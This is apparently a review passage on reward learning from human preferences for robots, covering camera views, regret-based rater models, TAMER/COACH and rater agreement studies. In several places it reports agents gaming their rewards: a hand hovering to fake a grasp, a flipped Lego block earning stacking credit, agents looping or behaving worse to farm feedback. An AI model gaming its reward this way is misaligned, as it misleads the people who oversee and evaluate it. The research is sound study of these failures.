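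Extra camera views have been tested with learned reward models, not with human judges. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had their model judge 180 recordings of real robots stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. Two thirds of the recordings showed partial or complete failures. The model classified 83.9% correctly from one view and 92.8% from several. They attribute many errors of single-view models to moments when the hand covers the block. They also trained successful policies with their model, but their ablation tests on those policies removed other parts of the method, not the extra views, so we don't know how much the views contributed to the robot's behaviour.

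How the views are combined matters. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that a cube on top of another cube and a cube behind it can look alike to one camera. They trained models to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. On the cube-stacking task, the average error was about 0.14 with one camera, 0.15 when they averaged separate estimates from two cameras, and 0.05 when a model processed both views together. That model also received the camera positions, but on another task it did nearly as well without them. The comparisons are single runs, and Tu and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on these estimates.

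Averaging does poorly because views that hide a failure can outweigh one that shows it. *RMTL* (2026) describes a system that scores six views separately and rewards the robot with the mean, even though the scores for the same instant can differ widely. If B's hover earned the usual credit of 0.9 from four of the six cameras and nothing from the other two, its mean apparent return would be 0.57, still above A's 0.54. A person who sees the gap between hand and object in one view can disregard the others, provided the interface shows all of them.

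Sometimes the evidence missing from one image is visible at another moment. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the company's robot reasoning model now detects success from raw video instead of still images, to catch failures partway through a task. Video can show a spill that the final image misses, but it doesn't help when the hand hides the grasp throughout.

### State read-outs and inspection

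A state read-out determines the outcome from robot or simulator data instead of the image. The drawer experiment is the best evidence for this method, since the simulator's completion signal raised success with little change in wrong-drawer failures. On the physical arm, the policies trained on that signal opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials, close to the starting rate. Training took place in simulation, where every drawer's exact position is available. A real robot would need sensors to measure, for example, how far its fingers have closed or how hard they are pressing.

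Read-outs can also fail to show whether a robot did its task. The arm that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it earned a reward based on the block's exact height. Similarly, a finger sensor can confirm that the hand is holding something, but not that it is the right object.

Luo and colleagues also tested a fix that keeps the visual reward model. They redrew each recording with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, then scored the redrawn version. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, because the drawer never moved in the new images. In simulation, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The method requires software that can redraw the scene accurately. It only removes credit for moving the wrong object, so it would not detect a hand hovering in front of the right one.

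The remaining option is to inspect the result after the episode, for example by checking whether the object is still in the hand. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few complete observations, which are harder to obtain, with many partial ones that are easier to obtain, but they did not test this, and evidence from robots is missing. In the constructed example, inspections would not correct a reward model that receives only the original video, because it has to give A's grasps and B's hovers the same score. B stays ahead as long as that score is above zero. Each inspection result would have to serve directly as the reward for that trial. If all other trials keep the usual credit of 0.9 for an apparent grasp, A overtakes B once raters inspect a little over a third of the trials, chosen at random. Fewer inspections might be enough if the reward model also receives finger positions or contact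 forces, because it could then learn which readings accompany a real grasp and apply this to uninspected trials.

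## What a rater's choice refers to

Clearer camera views show raters what the robot did, but raters may still mean different things by "better". One may judge the robot by what it gained during the clip, another by whether it acted sensibly, and another mainly by where it ended up. The fitting procedure treats every label as having the same meaning, so it can misinterpret the choices of a careful rater who saw everything.

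### One pair, three answers

The 2017 training method assumes that raters compare the returns earned inside the two clips. Researchers call these partial returns because they leave out whatever happens after the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead, meaning how far the robot's actions fell short of the best ones available. Write V*(s) for the highest return the robot could still earn from state s. When every action has a predictable result:

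regret(A) = V*(start of A) − (R(A) + V*(end of A))

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

A clip's regret is the most reward the robot could have earned from the start of the clip, minus the most it can earn in total, given how it acted in the clip. If every action was the best available, the regret is 0.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In clip A, it starts three steps from the goal and moves two steps further away. In clip B, it starts nine steps away and moves two steps straight towards the goal.

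| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal, start and end | 3, then 5 | 9, then 7 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Best return available at the start | −3 | −9 |
| Partial return plus best return available at the end | −7 | −9 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The partial returns are equal, so raters who compare those should choose each clip half the time. Raters who compare regret should choose B 98% of the time. But a rater who looks mainly at the end of a clip, as the short-sighted raters in some simulations do, may choose A because its robot finishes closer to the goal. If this rater compares the totals of −7 and −9 and ignores where each robot started, the logistic formula predicts they will choose A 88% of the time.

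When both clips start in the same state, V*(start) cancels out, and regret gives the same ranking as those totals. In a task without chance, an experiment that uses only such pairs can't show whether raters judge the robot's decisions or its prospects.

Judging a clip by its decisions and judging it by its results can lead to different choices when the results are partly random. For such cases, Knox and colleagues define the regret of an action as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the average return from acting as well as possible from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the average return from taking action a first and then acting as well as possible. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins, but a rater who judges by results would prefer the clip with the win.

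### What partial return leaves out

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape reduces the reward inside the clip, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return. Similarly, a clip of one or two seconds could end just before a robot falls.

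Most raters would probably choose the escape. To fit that label, the reward model must give a low score to driving at the wall, before any damage has occurred, so its scores no longer describe reward alone. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, examines what happens when raters choose by regret but the fitting procedure assumes partial return. The reward model then learns the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each action's regret. In the example above, a step towards the goal would score 0 and a step away −2. A policy trained on these scores still heads for the goal, so the mistake can be harmless.

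It can also ruin a task that ends at the goal. A constant added to every step cancels out, so scores of 2 and 0 fit the labels as well as 0 and −2. With scores of 2 and 0, a robot that steps back and forth gains two points every two steps indefinitely, while one that reaches the goal stops gaining points. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is partly why many experiments, including those of 2017, use episodes of a fixed length.

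Choices based on partial return can also reveal too little about risk. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble is equally likely to lose 10 points or win some other amount. A rater who always picks the higher return ranks a win above safety and safety above a loss, whether the win is worth 9 points or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10, so these labels can't identify the best policy, however many are collected. A rater who sometimes errs would reveal more, provided errors become rarer as the difference in return grows. Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret always identify the best policies, given unlimited labels for every possible pair.

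### Choices in a delivery task

To find out which account describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The raters judged a delivery van's moves on a ten-by-ten grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracted one point on ordinary road and two on brick, coins added one, and roadblocks subtracted one. The raters learned these values as sums of money and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, most of them three moves long.

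The researchers excluded people who did poorly on a test about the task or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. This left 1,812 labels from 50 people. They measured the fit of each account by the average cross-entropy loss on labels held back from fitting:

| Account | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Equal odds for every pair | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the recorded answer. Regret fits better but leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. All the raters had learned the same values, so differences in what they wanted are unlikely to be the main cause of the poor fit.

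A more direct test grouped pairs of clips that had the same difference in partial return. Within these groups, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, so they were using information that partial return leaves out. However, because every move in this task had a predictable result, the study can't show whether they were judging the van's decisions or the change in its prospects.

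The choice of account mattered most when labels were scarce. With about 180 labels or more, both accounts always produced near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret account produced them more often than the partial-return account. The researchers had also collected extra pairs in which one clip reached the end of the task early, which helped partial return in this comparison. Without those pairs, policies learned under the partial-return assumption did worse than random movement.

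Judging by regret requires raters to recognise the best available action. Knox and colleagues made this difficult on purpose, but their raters had practised the task. Novices may not be able to do it, since many had trouble with path length in the *FARPLS* interviews.

Regret is also harder to compute, because the fitting procedure has to re-estimate the best achievable return each time it changes the reward model. Knox and colleagues approximated that return using a set of policies prepared in advance, which is much easier on a small grid than for a robot with many joints.

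### Judgements that turn on key moments

A rater may also remember a few striking moments and pay little attention to the rest. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one:

score(A) = Σ w(t) · r(t), summed over the time steps t of clip A

The reward r(t) can depend on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight w(t) can depend on the whole clip. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, learns the rewards and weights from the labels. The weights add up to 1 and can concentrate on a fall, a turn or the last few steps.

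Weighting alone would not break the tie between the two clips in the goal example. Every step has a reward of −1, so each clip scores −1 whatever the weights. The reward also has to depend on earlier steps, for example by being higher when the robot is nearer the goal than before.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on tasks with stored recordings, using between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. They supplied the labels themselves, because they considered crowd workers' labels too noisy. The standard reward model looked only at the current step. Another comparison model used the history of the clip but gave every step equal weight. The table gives average scores over eight runs, with the benchmark reward as a reference:

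| Tasks | Standard model | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer | Benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm, success rate (%) | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The advantage was large in the maze and small for the robot arm. In two maze clips that the researchers examined closely, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. A rater could plausibly notice these moments, but two clips are too few to show what raters generally attend to.

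The scores are weak evidence that people weight moments unequally. Preference Transformer also did well on labels from a synthetic rater that compared plain sums of the benchmark reward, so some of its advantage must have another cause. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history helps it learn a more useful reward. But on some easier tasks, the comparison models did worse with human labels than with synthetic ones, which suggests that the human choices contained something those models couldn't represent.

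The weights help to explain the raters' choices during fitting, but the policy trains on the rewards r(t) without them. A fall that dominated a rater's judgement therefore has no extra effect on the policy's return unless the reward for that step is also very low.

The case for using history is stronger. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a double backflip, which it failed to learn from a reward based only on the current step. The robot's position at one instant doesn't show whether it is on its first or second rotation.

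### Moving raters towards one account

Researchers can try to make people answer as the formula assumes, instead of changing the formula to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. One reason is that partial return is simpler to fit than regret.

They tried three methods of influencing people's choices. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret while people chose, without telling them to use it. This requires knowing the true reward, so it served only as a test of how far people could be influenced. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with practice and corrections. In one version, people then switched to a new task with a spaceship and different rewards. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about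 "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

The table shows how often people's labels matched those of a rater who always follows the intended account, first in the control group and then in the influenced group:

| Change | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on display | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
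| Question only | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Regret matched the control groups' choices better than partial return did in every experiment, as in the earlier study, but its match with people's choices was also harder to increase. People trained to use regret reported more difficulty concentrating on the new task than those trained to use partial return, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret tired them.

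The figures for training include the effect of a changed question, because the trained groups were asked directly which path had the higher value on the measure they had learned. The groups were small, with 39 to 43 people each in the display experiment and nine or ten in the others. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for poor understanding or inattention. They tested significance as if the labels were independent, although each person gave about 50, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

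A question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the task with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to the van's prospects. Agreement with that account rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%. A separate measure of fit showed a significant shift towards regret, which this question was not meant to encourage.

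Changing the labels did not always improve the learned reward. Training people to use the partial return model on the original task produced labels that fitted that model well but often led to poor policies. Much of the problem came from having too few pairs in which one clip ended early. Results improved when the researchers added 50 such pairs with synthetic labels.

One objection is that this approach alters the answer it is meant to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that it changes how people express their values, not the values themselves. They also show that the training did more than improve people's understanding of the task, since better understanding alone should have made their choices fit both accounts better. But everyone had been told what each coin and roadblock was worth, so the experiments can't show what happens to values people already hold.

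The raters did not fully accept the rules they were taught. Asked how often they agreed with their rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained on the original task averaged 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Their labels can still be useful if the fitting procedure uses the same rule. A rater who has learned to count only what happens in the clip will correctly favour the car that is about to hit the wall, but the reward model has to learn the penalty for crashing from other clips.

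The objection is stronger when instructions tell raters what to value than when they only clarify the question, for example by asking raters to ignore what happens after a clip. The 2017 instructions for Hopper gave raters part of the answer by telling them that the robot's forward movement mattered more than its height.

### Praise and blame while the agent learns

Raters can also give feedback on single actions while they watch an agent learn. Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) fits a model that predicts a person's praise or blame for each action in each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding up feedback it might receive later. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains that a person who praises an action has already considered its long-term effects,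 so the feedback serves as a value, like Q*, rather than a reward for a single step.

In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each trained an agent to play a bowling video game from screen images. After 15 minutes of training, every agent matched or exceeded the people's own average score.

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback however well the agent currently performs. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. People rated each step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). In the first two rounds, each dog walked through the green cells, took a safe detour or followed the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback for its first step.

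| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad (through the green cells) | +9.8 |
| Mediocre (safe detour) | −18.3 |
| Good (best route) | −10.8 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on what they had seen before and to criticise it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback reflects the advantage of an action over the agent's current policy π:

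A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows π from state s. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent has learned to take the best action nearly always, the middle one has an advantage of about −1 and the best one has an advantage close to 0. Regret is the same kind of comparison, but with the best possible policy instead of the current one.

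People often praise an action less once the agent has learned it. This is a problem for TAMER, which then lowers its estimate of the action's value, and the agent may stop taking it. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case of such unlearning on a physical robot. Behaving worse can also bring an agent more feedback. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier research in which an agent was made to do this whenever feedback became less frequent. It received more feedback but performed worse.

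MacGlashan and colleagues built their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), around the advantage. It changes the policy directly after each piece of feedback f:

change in policy = learning rate × f × gradient of ln π(a | s)

In COACH, praise makes an action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged, so a rater can stop praising a learned action without the agent unlearning it. If the average feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. The researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

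On a robot it can be unclear even which action the feedback refers to. People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and the TurtleBot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made six to 24 further decisions by the time feedback arrived. COACH uses a fixed delay to assign feedback to an earlier moment, and spreads some of the credit over the steps before it.

The dog experiment only partly supports the advantage formula. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of 0, yet people gave it clearly negative feedback, no milder than they gave a good dog whose behaviour had become worse. Perhaps they lost patience with a dog that had ignored their criticism for two rounds. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour, but weaker evidence that people calculate something like an advantage. People also can't see the agent's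 policy, so they have to infer it from the behaviour they watch.

### More praise than blame

Raters also tend to give more praise than blame. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, observed this bias and found that it can create "positive circuits" when an agent adds up future feedback. Suppose a person gives +2 for each step towards a goal and −1 for each step back. An agent that walks back and forth gains one point every two steps for as long as it continues, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the feedback. The total therefore rewards the agent for not reaching the goal, even though each piece of feedback is a sensible comment on one step.

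TAMER avoids these loops because its agent considers only the feedback for its next action. In COACH, generosity does no harm on average if the rater adds the same amount to the feedback for every action, because the extra praise cancels out across the actions available in a state. Generosity distorts learning if the rater applies it only to some actions, for instance by encouraging attempts that look clever but fail.

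The bias is not universal, since average feedback was negative for two of the three groups in the dog experiment. It may also depend on the robot's appearance, a connection that *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) investigates.

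## How often raters agree with each other, with themselves and with a benchmark

When two raters disagree about the same pair of clips, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may mean different things by "better". Researchers can't tell which from a single label, but they can learn more by comparing labels with other raters' labels, the same rater's earlier answers, and the benchmark reward.

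### Three measures

To measure agreement between raters, a researcher gives several people the same pair of clips and counts how often two of them give the same answer. The raw percentage can mislead, because people also agree by luck. Two raters who both press "left" 90% of the time without looking will agree on 82% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, published in 1971, corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

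P is how often two raters agree, averaged over all questions. Pₑ is how often they would agree if everyone answered at random but used each answer as often as the real raters did. It equals the sum of the squares of each answer's share of the ratings. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose five raters answer four questions, and "left" gets 5, 4, 1 and 0 votes. On the first and last questions, all ten pairs of raters agree. On the other two, six of the ten pairs agree, so P is (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1) / 4 = 0.8. Half of all votes are for "left", so Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.6. If "left" had received 5, 5, 4 and 1 votes, P would still be 0.8, but "left" would have three quarters of the votes, which would raise Pₑ to 0.625 and lower kappa to 0.47.

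A majority vote can be reliable even when kappa is low. Suppose one clip in every pair is better, equally often the left or the right one, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Kappa is then (2p − 1)². Raters with a kappa of 0.1 are right only 66% of the time, but a majority of 50 such raters would pick the better clip about 99% of the time. This holds only if their mistakes are independent.

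Self-consistency is how often a rater repeats an answer when the same pair comes back later, preferably with the clips on opposite sides, so that a habit of pressing "left" shows up as inconsistency. The match with the benchmark is the share of labels that agree with a synthetic rater's. Together, the three measures can separate some causes of disagreement, as these invented cases show:

| Raters | Agree with each other | Agree with themselves | Match the benchmark |
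|---|---|---|---|
| All use the benchmark's criterion but slip on 10% of answers | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| Half use the benchmark's criterion, half use one that differs on 40% of pairs; no slips | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| All share one criterion that differs from the benchmark on 30% of pairs; no slips | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The first two cases look almost the same unless raters see the same pair twice. The last case is ambiguous even with all three measures, because the raters may have a better criterion than the benchmark, or the same camera angle may have misled all of them, as with the hand that hovered in front of an object.

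### Fifty labels for every pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, measured two of these three kinds of agreement. The Apple researchers recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries through an internal crowdsourcing platform. The participants gave about 280,000 answers about a simulated two-legged walker learning to stand, walk or run.

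Training lasted 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of labelling between steps 10,000 and 190,000. In each round, the system picked 200 pairs of clips on which copies of the reward model disagreed, and 50 people judged each pair. Each person could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs for which the majority answered "cannot tell", at most 27 in a round, and trained the reward model on a random 100 of the rest. They trained other policies on a synthetic rater's labels and on the benchmark reward itself. A score of 1 means a policy earned as much benchmark reward as one trained on that reward directly.

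The first round gives the cleanest comparison. No policy had yet received any information about its task, so people judged the same clips for all three tasks, and the synthetic rater labelled those clips too. The researchers then trained each policy for 20,000 steps on the resulting reward model:

| Task | Majority matched the synthetic rater | Score with human labels | Score with synthetic labels |
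|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Policies trained on human labels scored higher on the benchmark reward than those trained on synthetic labels in all three tasks, even though the human labels often contradicted that reward. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties explain this. At this stage the walker mostly flails, and the synthetic rater always picks the clip with the higher return, however small the difference. People often called a tie, which teaches the reward model to score both clips about equally. The researchers did not test this explanation by letting the synthetic rater call ties too. Doing so would probably also have raised the agreement between human and synthetic labels, because a human tie can never match a rater that always picks a side. Some of the 42% of mismatches on the running task may therefore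 be ties rather than opposite choices.

Agreement between raters was low at first, with a kappa of about 0.1 across the tasks, and rose to 0.45 by the last round. In the simple two-answer model above, this would mean the share of raters who pick the better clip rose from 66% to 84%. These percentages are rough because the real raters had four answers.

It seems natural to keep only the labels on which people agree. Metcalf and colleagues tried this with the first round by training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or a random 100:

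| Task | Random 100 pairs | 100 with most agreement | 100 with least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the least agreement produced the worst policies, but the pairs with the most agreement produced worse policies than a random selection on two tasks and at most slightly better ones on the third. One plausible reason is that people agree most on obvious pairs, from which the reward model learns little about close cases. The comparison is also coarse, because only 173 pairs were usable and 27 of them were therefore in both the top 100 and the bottom 100.

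### Why human labels seemed to get worse

Over the first 190,000 steps as a whole, policies trained on human and synthetic labels scored about the same, for example 0.59 and 0.60 on standing. Afterwards the human-trained policies fell behind:

| Task | Human labels, steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Synthetic labels, same steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.53 | 0.60 |

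Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide a policy less well once its behaviour is close to the goal. This may be true, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations for the results.

The gap appeared only after the last round of labelling. Each policy then trained on a reward model that no longer received corrections, and could learn behaviour that nobody had judged. On such behaviour, a reward model trained to rate many pairs as ties may fail differently from one trained on strict rankings. Since the reward model learns from all the labels collected so far, the early labels could be the cause as well as the late ones.

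The two conditions also used different clips after the first round, because each policy generated its own and each reward model influenced which pairs the system picked next. The late scores therefore reflect each condition's whole training history. To test late labels fairly, researchers would have to have people and the synthetic rater label the same clips near the end of training, as in the first round, and then train two copies of the same policy, one on each set of labels.

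The benchmark is also a doubtful measure of walking. Metcalf and colleagues found that the "walk" people had taught was actually a run, with both feet off the ground at once. They couldn't tell from the pictures whether both feet also left the ground in the behaviour taught as a run, and they note that the two gaits may be swapped. The "walk" still earned 0.80 of the benchmark reward, so that reward evidently doesn't require walking in the ordinary sense. A match with the benchmark can't show whether the raters overlooked the difference, considered it unimportant or never had a proper walk to choose.

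The claim that labelling gets harder late in training also conflicts with the rise in agreement. Metcalf and colleagues list among their main findings that the task becomes challenging for people as the policy improves, but later suggest that it becomes easier, possibly because more pairs contain one clearly better clip. Both claims can be true if people easily agree on which clip is better but no longer notice the differences that the benchmark reward measures. This explanation fits the walking task, where people's match with the synthetic rater fell in the last two rounds while their agreement with each other was high. It does not fit the other tasks. On standing, which had by far the largest gap in the final scores, the match rose slightly.

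### Mistakes and different goals in Atari

Raters can differ from the benchmark because they made a mistake or because they have a different goal. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tried to tell these apart. They trained agents on nine Atari games, first from recordings of an expert player and then from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Most runs used a synthetic rater that followed the game's score. In others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning gave up to 6,800 labels per game.

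The contractors' labels led to better play than synthetic labels only in Beamrider. In most games the results were similar, and in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge the contractors' labels led to clearly worse play.

Ibarz and colleagues report that between 5% and 10% of human labels were mistakes. To test the effect of such mistakes, they added errors to the synthetic labels at various rates. Rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rarely changes. Most pairs of clips in such a game show no reward and should count as ties. If 100 of 6,800 pairs contain a reward, and raters wrongly pick a winner in 5% of the others, the data will include 335 false preferences, more than three for every pair that contains a reward.

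Random mistakes explain only part of the poor results. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could benefit from dropping the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. These labels were consistent with a sensible goal, but the researchers graded the agent on a different one.

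The raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, although the instructions told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. Ibarz and colleagues had expected such encouragement to help in games that require a lot of exploration, but it trapped the agents in repetitive, useless behaviour.

This evidence is limited because the comparison of learned rewards had only one human-labelled run per game. Ibarz and colleagues also do not explain how they separated mistakes from differences in goals in their estimate that 5% to 10% of labels were wrong. When fitting the reward model, they assumed, like Christiano and colleagues, that 10% of answers are random. Half of random choices between two clips are right by chance, so this assumption allows for only 5% wrong labels, the bottom of their estimated range.

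### Labels that contradict the benchmark more often than coin tosses

A set of human labels for a simulated robot hand is harder to interpret than the Atari labels, where researchers could guess what the raters wanted. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked labels for the Adroit pen task, in which the hand uses its 24 joints to manipulate a pen. The labels contradicted the benchmark reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. The datasets, pen-human and pen-cloned, contain different recordings of the same task. Yang and colleagues call the labels "exceptionally noisy".

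If the labels had come from coin tosses, about half would have contradicted the benchmark. Random slips can raise the disagreement rate towards 50% but not past it, except by luck. A true disagreement rate of 60% would mean that the labels contain information, because reversing every label would match the benchmark 60% of the time.

But luck is a serious possibility, because each dataset has only 100 labelled pairs (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*). Coin tosses would contradict the benchmark on 60 or more of 100 pairs about 3% of the time, and on 55 or more about 18% of the time. Across both datasets, they would contradict it on 115 or more of 200 pairs about 2% of the time, so pure guessing is unlikely but not ruled out. These calculations assume no ties. If Yang and colleagues counted ties as contradictions, fewer than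 60% of the labels would be opposite choices.

Yang and colleagues took the pen labels from the collection that Kim and colleagues published with Preference Transformer. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which used the same collection, describes the raters as domain experts who followed specific criteria, and refers readers to the original work for those criteria. But Kim and colleagues give instructions only for their maze, running and robot-arm tasks, not for the pen task. They labelled the clips for those tasks themselves. If they also labelled the pen clips, the raters knew robotics well, which makes widespread guessing less likely, but their criterion is still unknown.

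On the documented tasks, the human raters' criterion differed from the benchmark. Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement between human raters and a synthetic rater throughout, and they show cases in which the human was clearly right. In one maze pair, the synthetic rater preferred the four-legged robot that was closer to the goal, although it had flipped over. The instructions had told the human rater to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer. In another pair, the synthetic rater did not account for the fact that a walking robot was falling. The pen labels may reflect a similar rule, perhaps that a steady grip is better than a pen that briefly points the right way, but this is a guess.

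The labels may also have been converted incorrectly. Kim and colleagues write the label as 1 when the second clip is better, while Yang and colleagues use 1 for the first clip. A mistake in converting between these conventions would turn a contradiction rate of 40% into 60%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it would be easy to check.

Policies trained on these labels score well on the benchmark, even though the labels mostly contradict it. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, An and colleagues scored 76 and 75 on the two datasets with a method that moves the policy towards preferred clips and away from rejected ones. Yang and colleagues scored 70 and 89. Much of this performance probably comes from the recordings used in training. These methods learn from a fixed set of recordings, including demonstrations by people, and a policy that stays close to competent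 recordings can do well even if its reward is wrong. Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on other data to avoid this effect, known as the "survival instinct". To find out what the pen labels contributed, researchers would have to train the same policies on shuffled and on reversed labels.

To support their reading with a different test, Yang and colleagues flipped a growing share of synthetic labels for a four-legged robot, and all the methods they compared got worse as the share approached 50%. This shows that random errors at such a rate would be harmful, but not that the pen labels contain them. Having several people each judge the 200 pen pairs twice would be more informative. If the raters agree with each other and with themselves but not with the benchmark, they are using another criterion or share an illusion. If they can't repeat their own answers, the labels are noise.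 One pass would take each rater 16 minutes at the 750 labels per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed for their contractors.

### Consistency over time

Neither the walker study nor the Atari study reports how often raters agreed with themselves. Metcalf and colleagues could not have measured this, because their platform did not let anyone judge the same pair twice. The gap matters because a rater's answers may change during a session as their attention fades or their idea of good behaviour shifts.

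Raters sometimes change their standards, as they did over knocked-over cans in the *FARPLS* interviews and over the virtual dog's detour. They were reacting to new information, so rest breaks would not prevent these changes.

Evidence on fatigue is thinner, but the amount and pace of the work give some idea of the risk. At 750 labels per hour, the 6,800 labels for one Atari game take about nine hours, although the contractors worked in batches about six hours apart. In the walker study, people gave an average of 138 answers and could stop whenever they liked, but one person gave 1,897. Kim and colleagues report that most of their datasets took no more than ten minutes to label. Some of these contained 500 pairs of three-second clips, which leaves at most 1.2 seconds per pair. Unless the figure is wrong, the raters must have decided before the clips ended or played them faster than normal.

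Whether tired raters do lasting damage depends on how fatigue changes their choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which is a hypothesis about language-model raters and contains no measurements, extends the Bradley-Terry formula so that the return depends on the rater's state s, such as rested or tired. The reward model then learns from the average over the states in which people worked:

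P(A over B) = average over s of 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A | s) − R(B | s))))

Suppose rested raters see a difference of 2 in favour of clip A and so choose it 88% of the time. If tired raters stop paying attention, they choose A half the time. If half the labels come from tired raters, A wins 69% of the time and the fitted difference shrinks from 2 to 0.8, but the reward model still ranks A higher. Suppose instead that tired raters judge by something easy to see, such as distance travelled, which favours B by 1. They then choose A 27% of the time. If three quarters of the labels come from tired raters, A wins 42% of the time and the reward model ranks B higher.

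Checks on agreement would not catch the second kind of fatigue if all the raters work under the same conditions. Agreement might even rise, because people who all rely on the same simple cue will agree more often. In the walker study, the clips also changed from round to round, and the raters may have changed too, so the rise in kappa does not show whether the raters stayed attentive.

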